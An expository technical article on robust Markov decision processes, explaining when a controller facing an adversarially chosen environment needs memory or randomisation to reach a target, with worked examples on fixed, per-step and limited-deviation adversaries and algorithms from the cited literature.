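# Controlling a Markov Decision Process When an Adversary Chooses the Environment: When Memory Is Needed

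## The control problem and its vocabulary

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that a controller steers one step at a time and that responds partly at random. Operations researchers have used MDPs since the 1950s, at first to manage inventories, and computer scientists now use them to verify protocols and plan the movements of robots. In the standard theory, the controller knows the probabilities that govern the system. In robust control, an adversary instead picks the probabilities from a known set, and the controller has to reach a target without being told which ones it faces. Sometimes the controller can do this by looking only at the current state of the system, but in other cases it must also remember the run so far. Which case applies depends on easily overlooked details of the adversary's choice.

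### States, actions and policies

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid. The states are the robot's coordinates, and the action "move east" usually takes it one cell east but may take it north if the navigation fails. The distribution over the next state depends only on the current state and action. An *environment* assigns one such distribution to every state-action pair.

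A *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing actions. (Much of the verification literature says "strategy" or "scheduler".) The most general policies are *history-dependent*, which means they may use every state visited and every action taken so far. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current state, so it treats every visit to a state the same way. *Finite-memory* policies, which lie between these two, are those that a machine with finitely many internal states can carry out. The machine updates its internal state after each step and chooses the next action from its internal state and the system's current state. If it has only one internal state, the policy is memoryless. The rule "guess whichever card has come up more often" is history-dependent but not finite-memory if the number of draws is unlimited, because one card's lead over the other can outgrow any fixed counter.

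Any of these policies may be *deterministic*, with a single action for each situation, or *randomised*, with a probability for each action. A randomised policy can still be memoryless, since the controller can toss a fresh coin at every visit to a state and forget the result.

The controller's task here is a *reachability specification*: the run must visit a target state at some time, with no deadline and no penalty for delay. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that, for a known MDP, a wide class of richer requirements on infinite runs can be reduced to reachability. One first finds the states from which the controller can satisfy the requirement with probability 1, and then maximises the probability of reaching them.

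### Why a known environment needs no memory

An example MDP has three states: *start*, *target* and *lost*. A run that reaches *target* or *lost* stays there, so the controller chooses only at *start*, where it has three actions.

| Action at *start* | To *target* | Back to *start* | To *lost* |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| try | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| gamble | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

Gambling has the highest chance of immediate success. Trying has a lower chance, but it sometimes lets the controller try again. A controller that always tries succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2² × 0.6 + … = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

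Could a cleverer policy, one that remembers its failures, do better? Let v(s) be the highest probability of reaching the target from state s. It is 1 at the target, 0 at *lost*, and everywhere else it satisfies

v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and the sum runs over next states. To see why memory adds nothing, first put a limit of n steps on the run. With no steps left, the chance from *start* is 0. With one step left the best action is to gamble, for 0.7. With two left, trying is worth 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.74, and the next two values are 0.748 and 0.7496. At each stage the calculation needs only the best chance from the next state. How the run got there is irrelevant, since the same actions with the same probabilities are open to the controller after every history that ends in that state. These numbers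 therefore bound every policy, history-dependent and randomised ones included. They rise towards 0.75, and any run that reaches the target does so after finitely many steps, so no policy can exceed 0.75 when the limit is lifted. "Always try" attains it with no memory at all.

A controller that tries twice and then gambles needs three internal states to count its attempts, and gets 0.748. One that tosses a fair coin between trying and gambling at each visit gets about 0.72. In general, the supremum over all policies equals the maximum over the deterministic memoryless ones, of which there are finitely many. This result is old, and *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses it in this form. It relies on there being no deadline. With one step left the controller should gamble and with two it should try, so under a deadline it needs a clock, or a model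 whose states include the time.

At *start*, the equation for v is v = max{v, 0.6 + 0.2v, 0.7}, where the first term comes from waiting. At v = 0.75, waiting and trying both attain the maximum. Waiting once does no harm, because the controller returns to *start* with the same prospects, but a controller that always waits never reaches the target. The waiting term also allows every number from 0.75 to 1 to satisfy the equation. The true value is the least solution, 0.75, which the step-by-step calculation from 0 approaches.

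Loops of this kind are called *end components*. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the controller can keep the run forever and can move from any state to any other. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) restates the standard result that the solution is unique when there are no end components. When there are, a calculation that starts from an upper bound can stall. Palasamudram and colleagues show a small MDP in which the upper and lower bounds on a two-state loop stay at 1 and 0 however long the iteration runs. They fix this by merging the loop into a single state and keeping only the actions that leave it.

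A controller needs a rule for choosing among the maximising actions. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the idea behind one. Its certificate for a lower bound on v gives each state a second number, which bounds the state's distance to the target along actions that do not lower the expected value. This distance must be finite wherever the claimed value is positive. In the example, trying has a positive chance of reaching the target in one step, while waiting never gets any closer. A policy attains v if, at every state, it picks a maximising action that has some chance of shortening the distance.

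Much of the literature on robust MDPs measures success by *discounted reward*, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ below 1. The trap then disappears, because each step of waiting reduces the reward by a factor of γ, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that any memoryless policy made up of maximising actions is optimal. But discounting can also change which action is best. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target and γ = 0.5, always trying is worth 0.33 and gambling 0.35, so the controller should gamble. Results for one setting therefore do not automatically hold in the other.

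### Adding the adversary

The controller may know only a set of possible environments, called the *uncertainty set*. For example, an engineer who estimates transition probabilities from limited data can put a margin of error around each estimate, and the set then contains every environment within those margins. The adversary is a way to work out what a policy can guarantee over the whole set, and need not represent a real opponent. Grand-Clément notes that if the set contains the true environment with probability 95 per cent, a policy chosen for its worst case achieves at least its guaranteed return with at least that probability.

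For a policy σ and an environment e, write P(σ, e) for the probability that the run reaches the target. The *worst-case value* is

sup over policies σ of min over environments e of P(σ, e),

with an infimum in place of the minimum when the set is infinite. The order of the two operations matters a good deal. Reading from the left, the controller commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the environment that is worst for that policy. Under the reverse order, min over e of sup over σ, the controller would see the environment first and could tailor its policy to it.

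An example in Raskin (2026), *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, shows how far apart the two values can be. At a single state, the controller chooses between actions a and b. In the first environment, a leads to the target and b to a dead end, and in the second, b leads to the target and a to a dead end. A controller that knew the environment would reach the target with probability 1 in both, so the reversed order gives 1. If the controller doesn't know the environment, always playing a gives probability 0 in the second environment, and always playing b gives 0 in the first. Tossing a fair coin gives 1/2 in each, which is the worst-case value. Randomising never raises the best achievable probability in a known environment, but here the controller can't guarantee a probability above 0 without it. Memory doesn't help, because the first action decides the outcome.

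The argument for memoryless policies relied on the controller having the same prospects, and the same best action, after every history that ends in a given state. This can fail in longer runs when the environment is hidden, because two histories can end in the same state but point to different environments, and a memoryless policy has to treat them alike.

Whether this matters depends on three questions, which recur in every case below. The first is when the adversary chooses. A *fixed adversary* chooses the environment once, before the run, so what the controller sees early in the run is evidence about what will happen later. A *per-step adversary* chooses new transition probabilities at every step, so past observations don't help predict future transitions unless the adversary's choices are linked. A related question is whether the choice at one state restricts the choices at others. If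 it doesn't, the uncertainty set is *rectangular*.

In the formula above, the adversary knows the controller's policy, including the probabilities with which it randomises, but not the outcome of the randomisation. If the adversary saw that outcome before choosing the environment in Raskin's example, the guaranteed probability would drop from 1/2 to 0. For a per-step adversary, the model must also specify whether the adversary sees the state, the history and the action the controller has just taken.

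A controller might need to succeed with probability 1, or only with the highest probability it can guarantee, and the memory required can differ between the two.

### Worst-case value and regret

A controller that maximises its worst case can end up sacrificing a great deal in a favourable environment for a small gain in a hopeless one. *Regret* offers another yardstick. A policy's regret in an environment is the shortfall of its success probability against the best policy for that environment, had the controller known it. Suppose the best achievable probability is 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.4 in environment 2, and compare two policies:

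| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Policy X has the better worst case, but policy Y has the smaller maximum regret. X achieves the best possible probability in environment 2 but falls 0.4 short of it in environment 1, whereas Y falls 0.1 short in each. The two criteria disagree because the best achievable probability is lower in one environment than in the other. If that probability is the same number c in every environment, the largest regret is c minus the worst case, so both criteria rank all policies the same way. In Raskin's two-action example, c = 1, and the coin toss has a worst case of 1/2 and a regret of 1/2.

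### Success with probability 1

There are two standards for a controller that needs certainty. Success is *almost-sure* if one policy reaches the target with probability 1 in every environment, with no bound required on how long the run takes. For example, a controller that can retry an action without risk, with a 60 per cent chance of success each time, will succeed with probability 1, though any finite number of attempts might all fail. Success is *limit-sure* if, for every ε > 0, some policy, which may depend on ε, reaches the target with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment.

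In a single known environment, the almost-sure and limit-sure standards coincide because an optimal policy always exists, so if policies can approach probability 1, one of them attains it. The standards can differ when the environment is hidden. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, describe a card game in which one of two card types is twice as common in the deck as the other. The player may draw as often as it likes, with the same odds each time, and must eventually guess which type is more common. Guessing after one draw is right with probability 2/3, and guessing the majority type after three draws is right with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. Enough draws bring the probability as close to 1 as the player wishes, but the guess may still be wrong after any finite number of draws, so the game is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

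As n grows, the policies "draw n times, then guess" approach the policy "draw forever", which is not optimal either, because it never guesses and so never wins. Discounted reward rules out this kind of discontinuity because rewards far in the future count for almost nothing. Grand-Clément shows that there is always a policy, possibly history-dependent, that attains the best worst-case discounted return. For reachability, policies may approach the worst-case value without any of them attaining it, so the value is defined with a supremum rather than a maximum.

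### Origins

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to Satia and Lave, who studied decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to compute policies by dynamic programming (a stage-by-stage calculation like the one for v above) when the adversary chooses independently at each state. Raskin and Sankur (2014) introduced the multi-environment MDP (MEMDP) in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*. In a MEMDP, one of finitely many environments is active, and it is fixed and hidden from the controller. They objected that treating the adversary's choices as independent from one round to the next gives overly pessimistic guarantees, because it doesn't account for what the controller could learn about the system from the history of the run.

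## Two environments, chosen once, at every step, or a limited number of times

An example from Raskin, with six states and two environments, shows how much a controller can gain by learning from the run and how easily it can lose that gain. The run starts at state s. The first move leads to state t in environment 1 and to state u in environment 2. Both t and u lead to state v, where the controller chooses between actions a and b. One action leads to the target x and the other to a dead end w.

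| | First move | Action a at v | Action b at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | s to t | dead end | target |
| Environment 2 | s to u | target | dead end |

Suppose first that the adversary is fixed. Every history that reaches v contains either t or u, so the controller can determine from it which environment is active. The policy "play b after t and a after u" reaches the target with probability 1 in both environments. It needs only two internal states, one for t and one for u.

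A memoryless policy must treat both arrivals at v alike. If it plays b with probability q, it succeeds with probability q in environment 1 and 1 − q in environment 2. The smaller of these is at most 1/2, and choosing q = 1/2 achieves this bound. Memory therefore raises the worst-case value from 1/2 to 1.

If the adversary chooses again when the run reaches v, before seeing the controller's action, the first move gives no information about what a and b will do. The choice at v then has the same form as the earlier two-action example. The memoryless coin toss guarantees 1/2, and no policy can guarantee more. If the adversary sees the action before choosing, every policy gets 0.

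The policy that was perfect against the fixed adversary succeeds with probability 0 against one that can switch environments, even if the adversary has to choose before the action. The adversary uses environment 1 for the first move and environment 2 at v, and the controller, having seen t, takes the action that leads to the dead end. A controller could hedge by following the evidence with probability q and going against it otherwise. It would then succeed with probability q if the environment stays the same and 1 − q if the adversary switches. Raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so the designer has to decide which adversary to plan for.

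### The same choice, many times over

In Raskin's example, the controller uses what it has learned only once. Grand-Clément gives a discounted example in which the controller faces the same choice repeatedly. The run starts at s₀. In one environment, action a₁ leads to a good state G and a₂ leads to a bad state B. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The run always returns to s₀ from G and B. The controller earns 1 each time it leaves G and nothing otherwise, so it can earn rewards only at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, counting from 0. If it knew the environment, it would collect all of them and its return would be γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), which is 4.74 at γ = 0.9.

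A memoryless policy that plays a₁ with probability x collects a fraction x of this return in one environment and 1 − x in the other. The best choice is x = 1/2, which guarantees ½γ/(1 − γ²), or 2.37.

A controller with memory can toss a coin at the first visit to s₀ and look at the result. If the action led to G, it repeats that action forever, and if it led to B, it switches to the other one forever. It gets the first reward with probability 1/2 and all later rewards for certain, so its return in both environments is

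γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)),

or 4.29 at γ = 0.9. Nothing does better against a fixed adversary, because any first move earns the first reward with probability 1/2 on average over the two environments. Ignorance costs this controller half of a single reward, about 0.45. The memoryless controller pays half of every reward.

Randomisation and memory each help here, and memory helps more. The best guarantees at γ = 0.9 are:

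| | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0 | 2.37 |
| History-dependent | 3.84 | 4.29 |

The deterministic policy with memory gives up the first reward in the worst case and collects the rest.

Keeping track of time cannot replace remembering the result of the first move. If the controller's probability of playing a₁ depends only on the time, its returns in the two environments still add up to 4.74, so at least one of them is at most 2.37.

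Memory also helps only because the adversary can't choose an environment between the two. Suppose it could choose a third, in which both actions lead to G with probability 1/2. Every policy earns 2.37 there, so the best guarantee drops to 2.37 with or without memory. Grand-Clément's set is rectangular, since only the transitions out of s₀ are uncertain, but it isn't convex, because it leaves out mixtures of its members. So rectangularity alone doesn't make memory useless against a fixed adversary.

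Discounting limits how long the controller needs to remember the history. Grand-Clément proves that, for any uncertainty set and any tolerance ε > 0, some policy within ε of the best guarantee stops using the history after a certain number of steps. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward from step H onwards is at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 the controller can ignore the history after 66 steps and lose less than 0.01. This bound on the number of steps grows without limit as ε approaches 0. Reachability objectives, which don't penalize delay, have no such cut-off.

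If the adversary chooses the environment again at every visit to s₀, before it sees the action, it can hold the chance of reaching G to 1/2 or less at each visit, whatever has happened before. No policy can then guarantee more than 2.37, and tossing a coin at every visit guarantees exactly that. The learning policy guarantees only 0.45, because the adversary can predict every action after the first and send the policy to B each time.

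### What a per-step adversary sees

Grand-Clément distinguishes three per-step adversaries by what they know when they choose the current step's transition probabilities. All three know the controller's policy and the history up to the previous action. An *after-action* adversary also sees the current state and the controller's action. A *before-action* adversary sees the current state but must choose before the controller acts. A *before-state* adversary sees neither the state nor the action, and must choose a complete environment from the uncertainty set.

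A before-state adversary can act like a fixed one by choosing the same environment at every step. A before-action adversary can make any choice a before-state adversary can, and an after-action adversary can make any choice a before-action adversary can. The controller's guarantee is therefore lowest against an after-action adversary, and it rises or stays the same as the adversary becomes before-action, then before-state, then fixed.

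An adversary that has seen the current state can take that state's transition probabilities from any environment in the uncertainty set, so links between states don't constrain it. In Raskin's example, a before-action adversary has the same options as if there were four environments, one for each combination of a first move and a pair of outcomes at v. An after-action adversary can also take the outcome of a from environment 1 and the outcome of b from environment 2, so that both lead to the dead end. Grand-Clément calls the enlarged sets *rectangular extensions*. The four-environment set is *s-rectangular*, because the choice at one state doesn't restrict the choice at another. The larger set is *sa-rectangular*, because the choices for different actions at the same state are independent too.

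For discounted reward and any compact uncertainty set (every finite set is compact), Grand-Clément proves that some memoryless policy is optimal among all policies against an after-action adversary, and that the same holds against a before-action adversary. The reason is the same as in a known environment, since the adversary's options, like the controller's, depend only on the current state. He also shows that, against a memoryless policy, the adversary can lower the reward just as much with one unchanging environment from the relevant extension as by varying its choices. These results also cover Raskin's example, because every run there ends after three moves and discounting multiplies every policy's score by the same factor.

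The controller doesn't need to randomise against an after-action adversary, because that adversary sees the result of any coin toss before it chooses the environment. Both examples show that the controller may need to randomise if the adversary chooses before the action.

Grand-Clément remarks that, perhaps surprisingly, the problem has better properties when the probabilities vary over time in these two ways than when they stay fixed. With a fixed adversary, finding the best guaranteed return is NP-hard in general even with only two environments, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. A controller facing an after-action or before-action adversary can ignore the history, so whoever computes its policy needs to consider only policies that do the same.

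### When the adversary doesn't know the current state

A before-state adversary is harder to analyse because it may have to keep track of the run. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, s₀ and s₁, and a single action, so the controller has no decisions to make. The controller earns 1 at each step where the state does not change. One environment always sends the run to s₀, and the other always sends it to s₁. A fixed adversary always leaves the controller with a positive return, even if it may pick a mixture of the two environments. An adversary that alternates between them can change the state at every step, which keeps the return at 0. It can time the alternation because it knows where its last choice sent the run.

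In general, such an adversary has only a probability distribution over the current state. Grand-Clément shows that, against a memoryless policy, it can base its choices on this distribution alone. It is therefore in much the same position as the decision maker in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), who sees the state only indirectly, through observations.

The controller may need memory as well, even though it always sees the state. Grand-Clément proves this with an example in which the run starts at s₀ or s₁ with probability 1/2 each, and the discount factor is 1/2. The controller earns 1 for moving from s₀ to G. G and B are final.

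| | From s₀ with a₁ | From s₀ with a₂ | From s₁ with either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | G | B | B |
| Environment 2 | B | G | s₀ |

At the first step, the adversary doesn't know whether the run is at s₀ or s₁. Choosing environment 2 is risky for the adversary, because a run that started at s₁ would survive and move to s₀. If that happens, the adversary knows at the second step that the run is at s₀. The controller can then do no better than toss a fair coin, which succeeds with probability 1/2.

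Let z be the probability that the controller plays a₁ if it starts at s₀. If the adversary begins with environment 1, the return is z/2, since only half of the runs start at s₀ and the others are lost. If it begins with environment 2, runs that start at s₀ contribute (1 − z)/2. Those that start at s₁ contribute 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, where the factors are the chance of starting at s₁, the discount for arriving a step later and the coin toss. The controller equalises the two returns:

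z/2 = (1 − z)/2 + 1/8, so z = 5/8 and the guaranteed return is 5/16.

The best policy therefore plays a₁ at s₀ with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 at the second. A memoryless policy must use the same probability z at both steps. For z above 1/2, the adversary's best reply at the second step reduces the controller's success probability to 1 − z, so if the adversary begins with environment 2, the return is (1 − z)/2 + (1 − z)/4 = 3(1 − z)/4. Setting this equal to z/2 gives z = 3/5 and a return of 3/10.

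The difference between 0.3125 and 0.3 is small, but it has a new source. The controller favours a₁ at first because the adversary's uncertainty about the state makes environment 1 the adversary's safer first choice. Once that uncertainty is gone, the controller stops favouring a₁. It only needs to keep track of the time step to do this. It isn't learning the environment, since the adversary can change it at the next step.

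The same argument gives the value of this example for the other adversaries:

| When the adversary chooses | Best policy | Best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the run | 3/8 | 3/10 |
| At every step, before seeing the state | 5/16 | 3/10 |
| At every step, after the state and before the action | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| At every step, after the action | 0 | 0 |

Against a fixed adversary, a controller that reaches s₀ from s₁ knows that environment 2 is active. It can then play a₂ and be sure of the reward, which raises its value from 5/16 to 3/8. A before-action adversary can see that a run starts at s₁ and choose environment 1 to send it straight to B, which leaves the controller with only the coin toss at s₀.

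### A limited number of deviations

A fixed adversary is often too weak and a per-step adversary too strong. Suppose an engineer estimates the transition probabilities at 20 states separately, and each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance that more than three are badly wrong is under 2 per cent, yet a rectangular uncertainty set allows all 20 to be wrong at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes an adversary between the two. The transition probabilities at each state may deviate, within a given set, from a *nominal* environment, which is the engineer's best estimate, but only a limited number of states may deviate. Bayesian methods also aim to be less pessimistic, but Mannor and colleagues point out that these methods assume prior information about how the parameters are distributed, which a cap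 on the number of deviations does not require.

Grand-Clément describes an adaptive version. At each step, the adversary sees the state and the action, then either keeps to the nominal probabilities or deviates from them. It may deviate at most k times in a run. The controller has to remember the number of deviations so far, because this determines how many the adversary has left. Given that number and the current state, the rest of the history is irrelevant. The controller therefore needs no further memory in an enlarged model with k + 1 copies of every state, one for each possible count.

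A small example shows how the controller can benefit from knowing how many times the adversary has deviated. A run passes through a corridor and then a junction, and the adversary may deviate at most once. In the nominal environment, every run gets from the corridor to the junction, but if the adversary deviates in the corridor, only half do. At the junction, the controller can take a shortcut, which always reaches the target in the nominal environment and never does if the adversary deviates there. It can also take a detour, which reaches the target with probability 0.8 whether or not the adversary deviates.

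Let v(s, j) be the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee from state s when the adversary has j deviations left. For runs of bounded length, the reachability version of Grand-Clément's equations is

v(s, j) = max over actions a of min{Σ P̂(s, a, s′) v(s′, j), min over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′, j − 1)},

where P̂ is the nominal environment, P ranges over the permitted deviations and both sums run over next states. When j = 0, only the nominal term remains. At the junction with no deviation left, the shortcut is safe and the value is 1. With one left, the shortcut is worth 0 and the detour 0.8. In the corridor the adversary compares 0.8, if it saves its deviation, with 0.5 × 1, if it uses it. It uses it, and the controller's guarantee is 0.5. To secure this, the controller must take the shortcut if the adversary has already deviated and the detour if it hasn't.

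The controller arrives at the junction from the corridor in both cases, having seen the same states and actions, so no amount of memory can reveal the count. If nobody tells it the count, it has to take the shortcut with a single probability q. It then gets 0.5 × (q + 0.8(1 − q)) if the adversary deviates in the corridor and 0.8(1 − q) if the adversary waits. The best choice is q = 4/9, which guarantees 4/9, or about 0.44, instead of the 0.5 it could guarantee if it knew the count.

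Grand-Clément's version assumes that the controller sees the count, which he stresses is a significant departure from the usual robust MDP, where the controller sees only states and actions. The controller generally can't tell from the states visited which transition probabilities were used, but it can be sure of a deviation if the run makes a transition that is impossible in the nominal environment.

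Raskin's first move is a transition of this kind. Suppose environment 1 is nominal and the adversary may deviate from it once. If the run goes to u, the adversary has used its deviation, so v must follow environment 1 and the controller should play action b. Against a fixed adversary, the controller should play action a after the same observation. If the run goes to t instead, the adversary can still deviate at v, where it can hold the controller to 0 if it sees the action first and to 1/2 if it doesn't. The right conclusion from an observation therefore depends on the limits the controller assumes for the adversary.

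### Counting the possibilities that remain

The number of past deviations is one example of a short summary that can replace the whole history. In *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu look for a wider class of uncertainty sets that allow such a summary, because the problem is computationally intractable for sets with arbitrary links between states. In their model, as Grand-Clément presents it, a run has a finite number of steps and visits each state at most once. The adversary chooses probabilities at each step, but all its choices together must fit at least one environment in the set. The controller sees these probabilities after each step.

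The controller's observations so far may rule out some of the possibilities for a group of states that the run hasn't visited yet. The set is *k-rectangular* if, for every such group, at most k different sets of possibilities can remain. The controller then needs to remember only which of the k applies, so the enlarged model has at most k times as many states as the original.

For an s-rectangular set, k is 1, because nothing seen at one state narrows the possibilities at another. With at most K deviations from a nominal environment, k is K + 1. Raskin's pair of environments has k = 3, because at v both environments may still be possible, or only the first, or only the second. Some sets are k-rectangular only for a very large k, which makes the enlarged model too big to be useful. Grand-Clément adds that it is unclear how to extend the idea to runs of unlimited length, where states recur.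 A controller that sees only the states also may not be able to tell which of the k cases it is in. In Raskin's example it can, because reaching t or u reveals exactly what the adversary chose at s.

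## An adversary that chooses separately at every state

Most work on robust MDPs assumes a rectangular uncertainty set, which lets the adversary make one state as bad as possible without limiting its choices at other states. In an sa-rectangular set, each state s and action a has its own set U(s, a) of permitted distributions over next states, and the adversary chooses one distribution from each U(s, a) independently.

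If the adversary sees the action, it and the controller take turns, as in a board game. At a state s, the controller picks an action a. The adversary then picks a distribution from U(s, a), and chance draws the next state from it. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, set this up as a game whose positions are the states, where the controller moves, and the state-action pairs, where the adversary moves. The highest probability of reaching the target that the controller can guarantee is 1 at the target, and everywhere else it satisfies

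v(s) = max over actions a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′),

where the sum runs over next states. As in a known environment, the true value is the least non-negative solution.

### Robust value iteration

In a variant of the earlier MDP with the states *start*, *target* and *lost*, the controller knows only a range for each probability. Each range is centered on the original probability.

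| Action at *start* | To *target* | Back to *start* | To *lost* |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| try | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| gamble | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 to 0.45 |

With ranges like these, the adversary gives every next state its lower limit and then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the next state that is worst for the controller. For "try", the lower limits add up to 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, the adversary adds 0.2 to *lost*, which brings it to its upper limit, and 0.1 to *start*. The worst distribution is therefore 0.5 to *target*, 0.2 back to *start* and 0.3 to *lost*, so trying is worth 0.5 + 0.2v, compared with 0.55 for gambling.

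Robust value iteration starts from v = 0 and applies the equation repeatedly. In the first round, gambling is best and gives 0.55. Trying is better in every later round, and the values become 0.61, 0.622 and 0.6244. They approach 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which the policy "always try" guarantees. The same policy would succeed with probability 0.75 if the midpoints were correct. In a larger model, the adversary must re-sort the next states every round because their values change.

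### Why the history doesn't help

The adversary can ensure that no policy reaches the target from s with probability greater than v(s). At each state-action pair, it picks a distribution that minimises the expected value of v at the next state, and it never changes this choice. Whatever the controller does or remembers, the expected value of v then can't rise from one step to the next. Since v is 1 at the target, the bound follows. This half of the proof only needs the sets to be compact, so that a minimising distribution exists.

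The other half, that a deterministic memoryless policy guarantees v(s), depends more on the shape of the sets. If they are finite, it follows from a classical theorem that both players have optimal deterministic memoryless strategies in turn-based games with finitely many positions and moves. A *polytope*, a set with flat sides like the ranges above, contains infinitely many distributions but has finitely many corners. The adversary minimises a weighted sum, so it can do equally well by choosing only corners, and the same theorem applies.

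Sets with curved sides have infinitely many corners, so Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille approximate them. For each deterministic memoryless policy, they take an environment in which its reward is within ε of its worst case. From these environments they build a smaller sa-rectangular set of polytopes inside the original. In the smaller set, some deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well as every history-dependent one. Returning to the original set can't raise the worst-case reward of any history-dependent policy, and it lowers that of the memoryless policy by at most ε. Since this holds for every ε > 0 and there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, one of them must be optimal. Their theorem concerns long-run average reward, but it also covers reachability. If the process stays in the target state once it arrives, and each step gives a reward of 1 there and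 0 elsewhere, the average reward is the probability of reaching the target.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that, for these sets, it makes no difference whether the controller commits to a policy before or after learning the environment. In the example, a controller that knew it faced the worst distribution for every action would still get only 0.625. Learning therefore can't raise the guarantee, even against a fixed adversary. In Raskin's two-action example, by contrast, a controller that knew the environment would always succeed.

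The proofs need compact sets. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with some probability p and otherwise changes nothing, and that p can be any number above 0 and up to 1/2. In every fixed environment, a controller that keeps trying succeeds with probability 1. But a per-step adversary can choose 1/4 for the first attempt, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on, which keeps the total chance of success below 1/2. If p had to be at least 0.01, the controller would succeed with probability 1 against both adversaries.

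When the controller's task is to avoid a state, the adversary may have no worst environment, even with compact sets. In an example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, the run leaves its initial state with probability α at each step, and it moves to the bad state with probability at most α(1 − α). For any α above 0, the adversary can make the run eventually reach the bad state with probability 1 − α. At α = 0, the run never leaves its initial state, so this probability is 0. The adversary can therefore bring the probability as close to 1 as it likes, but cannot make it equal 1. This problem does not arise when the task is to reach a state, because the adversary's minimising distributions always give it a worst environment.

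### Success with probability 1

A controller that needs certainty only has to know whether v(s) equals 1, which is easier to find out than v(s) itself. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, answer this question with an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Find the states from which the controller can't secure a positive chance of reaching the target.
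2. Find the states from which the adversary can secure a positive chance of reaching one of those.
3. Remove all of them, along with every action that might lead to them.

The procedure stops when its first step finds nothing. In one example, a chain of three states s₁, s₂ and s₃ ends in a pit. Action a leads from each state either to the target or one place further along the chain. The adversary can move the probabilities of these two outcomes up to about 0.14 away from 1/2. At s₁ and s₂, the controller can also stay in place.

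The first round removes the pit and s₃, where a is the only action. It leaves s₂, because the controller can avoid s₃ by staying at s₂. The algorithm then deletes a at s₂, because that action might lead to s₃. The controller can now only stay at s₂ and never reaches the target, so the second round removes s₂. The third round removes s₁ for the same reason. The guaranteed probabilities are about 0.36 at s₃, 0.59 at s₂ and 0.74 at s₁, so a longer chain would bring them closer to 1 without reaching it.

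When the algorithm stops, a single deterministic memoryless policy guarantees the controller a positive chance of success from every remaining state. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is some m > 0. The chance of success never falls below m during the run, so the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. Limit-sure and almost-sure success are therefore equivalent for compact sa-rectangular sets. They differ in Bordais and Raskin's card game, where the composition of the deck links the cards drawn to the winning guess.

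In tests with a time limit of 60 seconds, this algorithm solved 426 of 432 problems, and an earlier method based on stochastic games solved 81. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, which can't handle the curved sets in a third of the problems and computes a numerical value rather than a yes or no. On the 288 problems with flat-sided sets, the new algorithm solved 283 and the earlier method solved 81.

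### Requirements that need memory of their own

Asadi and colleagues also consider *parity objectives*, which can express a wide range of requirements on infinite runs. Every state has a number, and a run succeeds if the highest number that appears infinitely often is even. In one of their test problems, a robot on a slippery grid must alternate forever between supplies in the leftmost and rightmost columns. To head straight for the next supplies from the middle of the grid, the robot needs to know which side it visited last.

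The robot would need this memory even in a known environment, with no adversary. The standard remedy is to enlarge the model so that each state also records progress towards the requirement. A deterministic memoryless policy suffices in the enlarged model, and it corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original one. An sa-rectangular adversary does not increase the amount of memory needed.

*Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for computing the exact value of parity objectives when the sets are polytopes. The method repeatedly improves a deterministic memoryless policy. To evaluate the policy, it treats probability as a fluid that enters at the initial state and flows along the transitions. The adversary chooses how to split the flow at each state, subject to linear constraints, so a single linear programme finds the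 adversary's best choice. The controller then switches to any action that looks better for a single step.

That test can miss an improvement. Suppose the controller must avoid *lost*, and its policy is to leave its current state by a route that ends in *lost* half the time. Staying for one step and then leaving also has value 1/2, so the test finds no improvement, although staying forever would be safe. When no single step helps, the method checks, for each group of states with equal value, whether the controller could win with probability 1 if the adversary kept the run inside the group.

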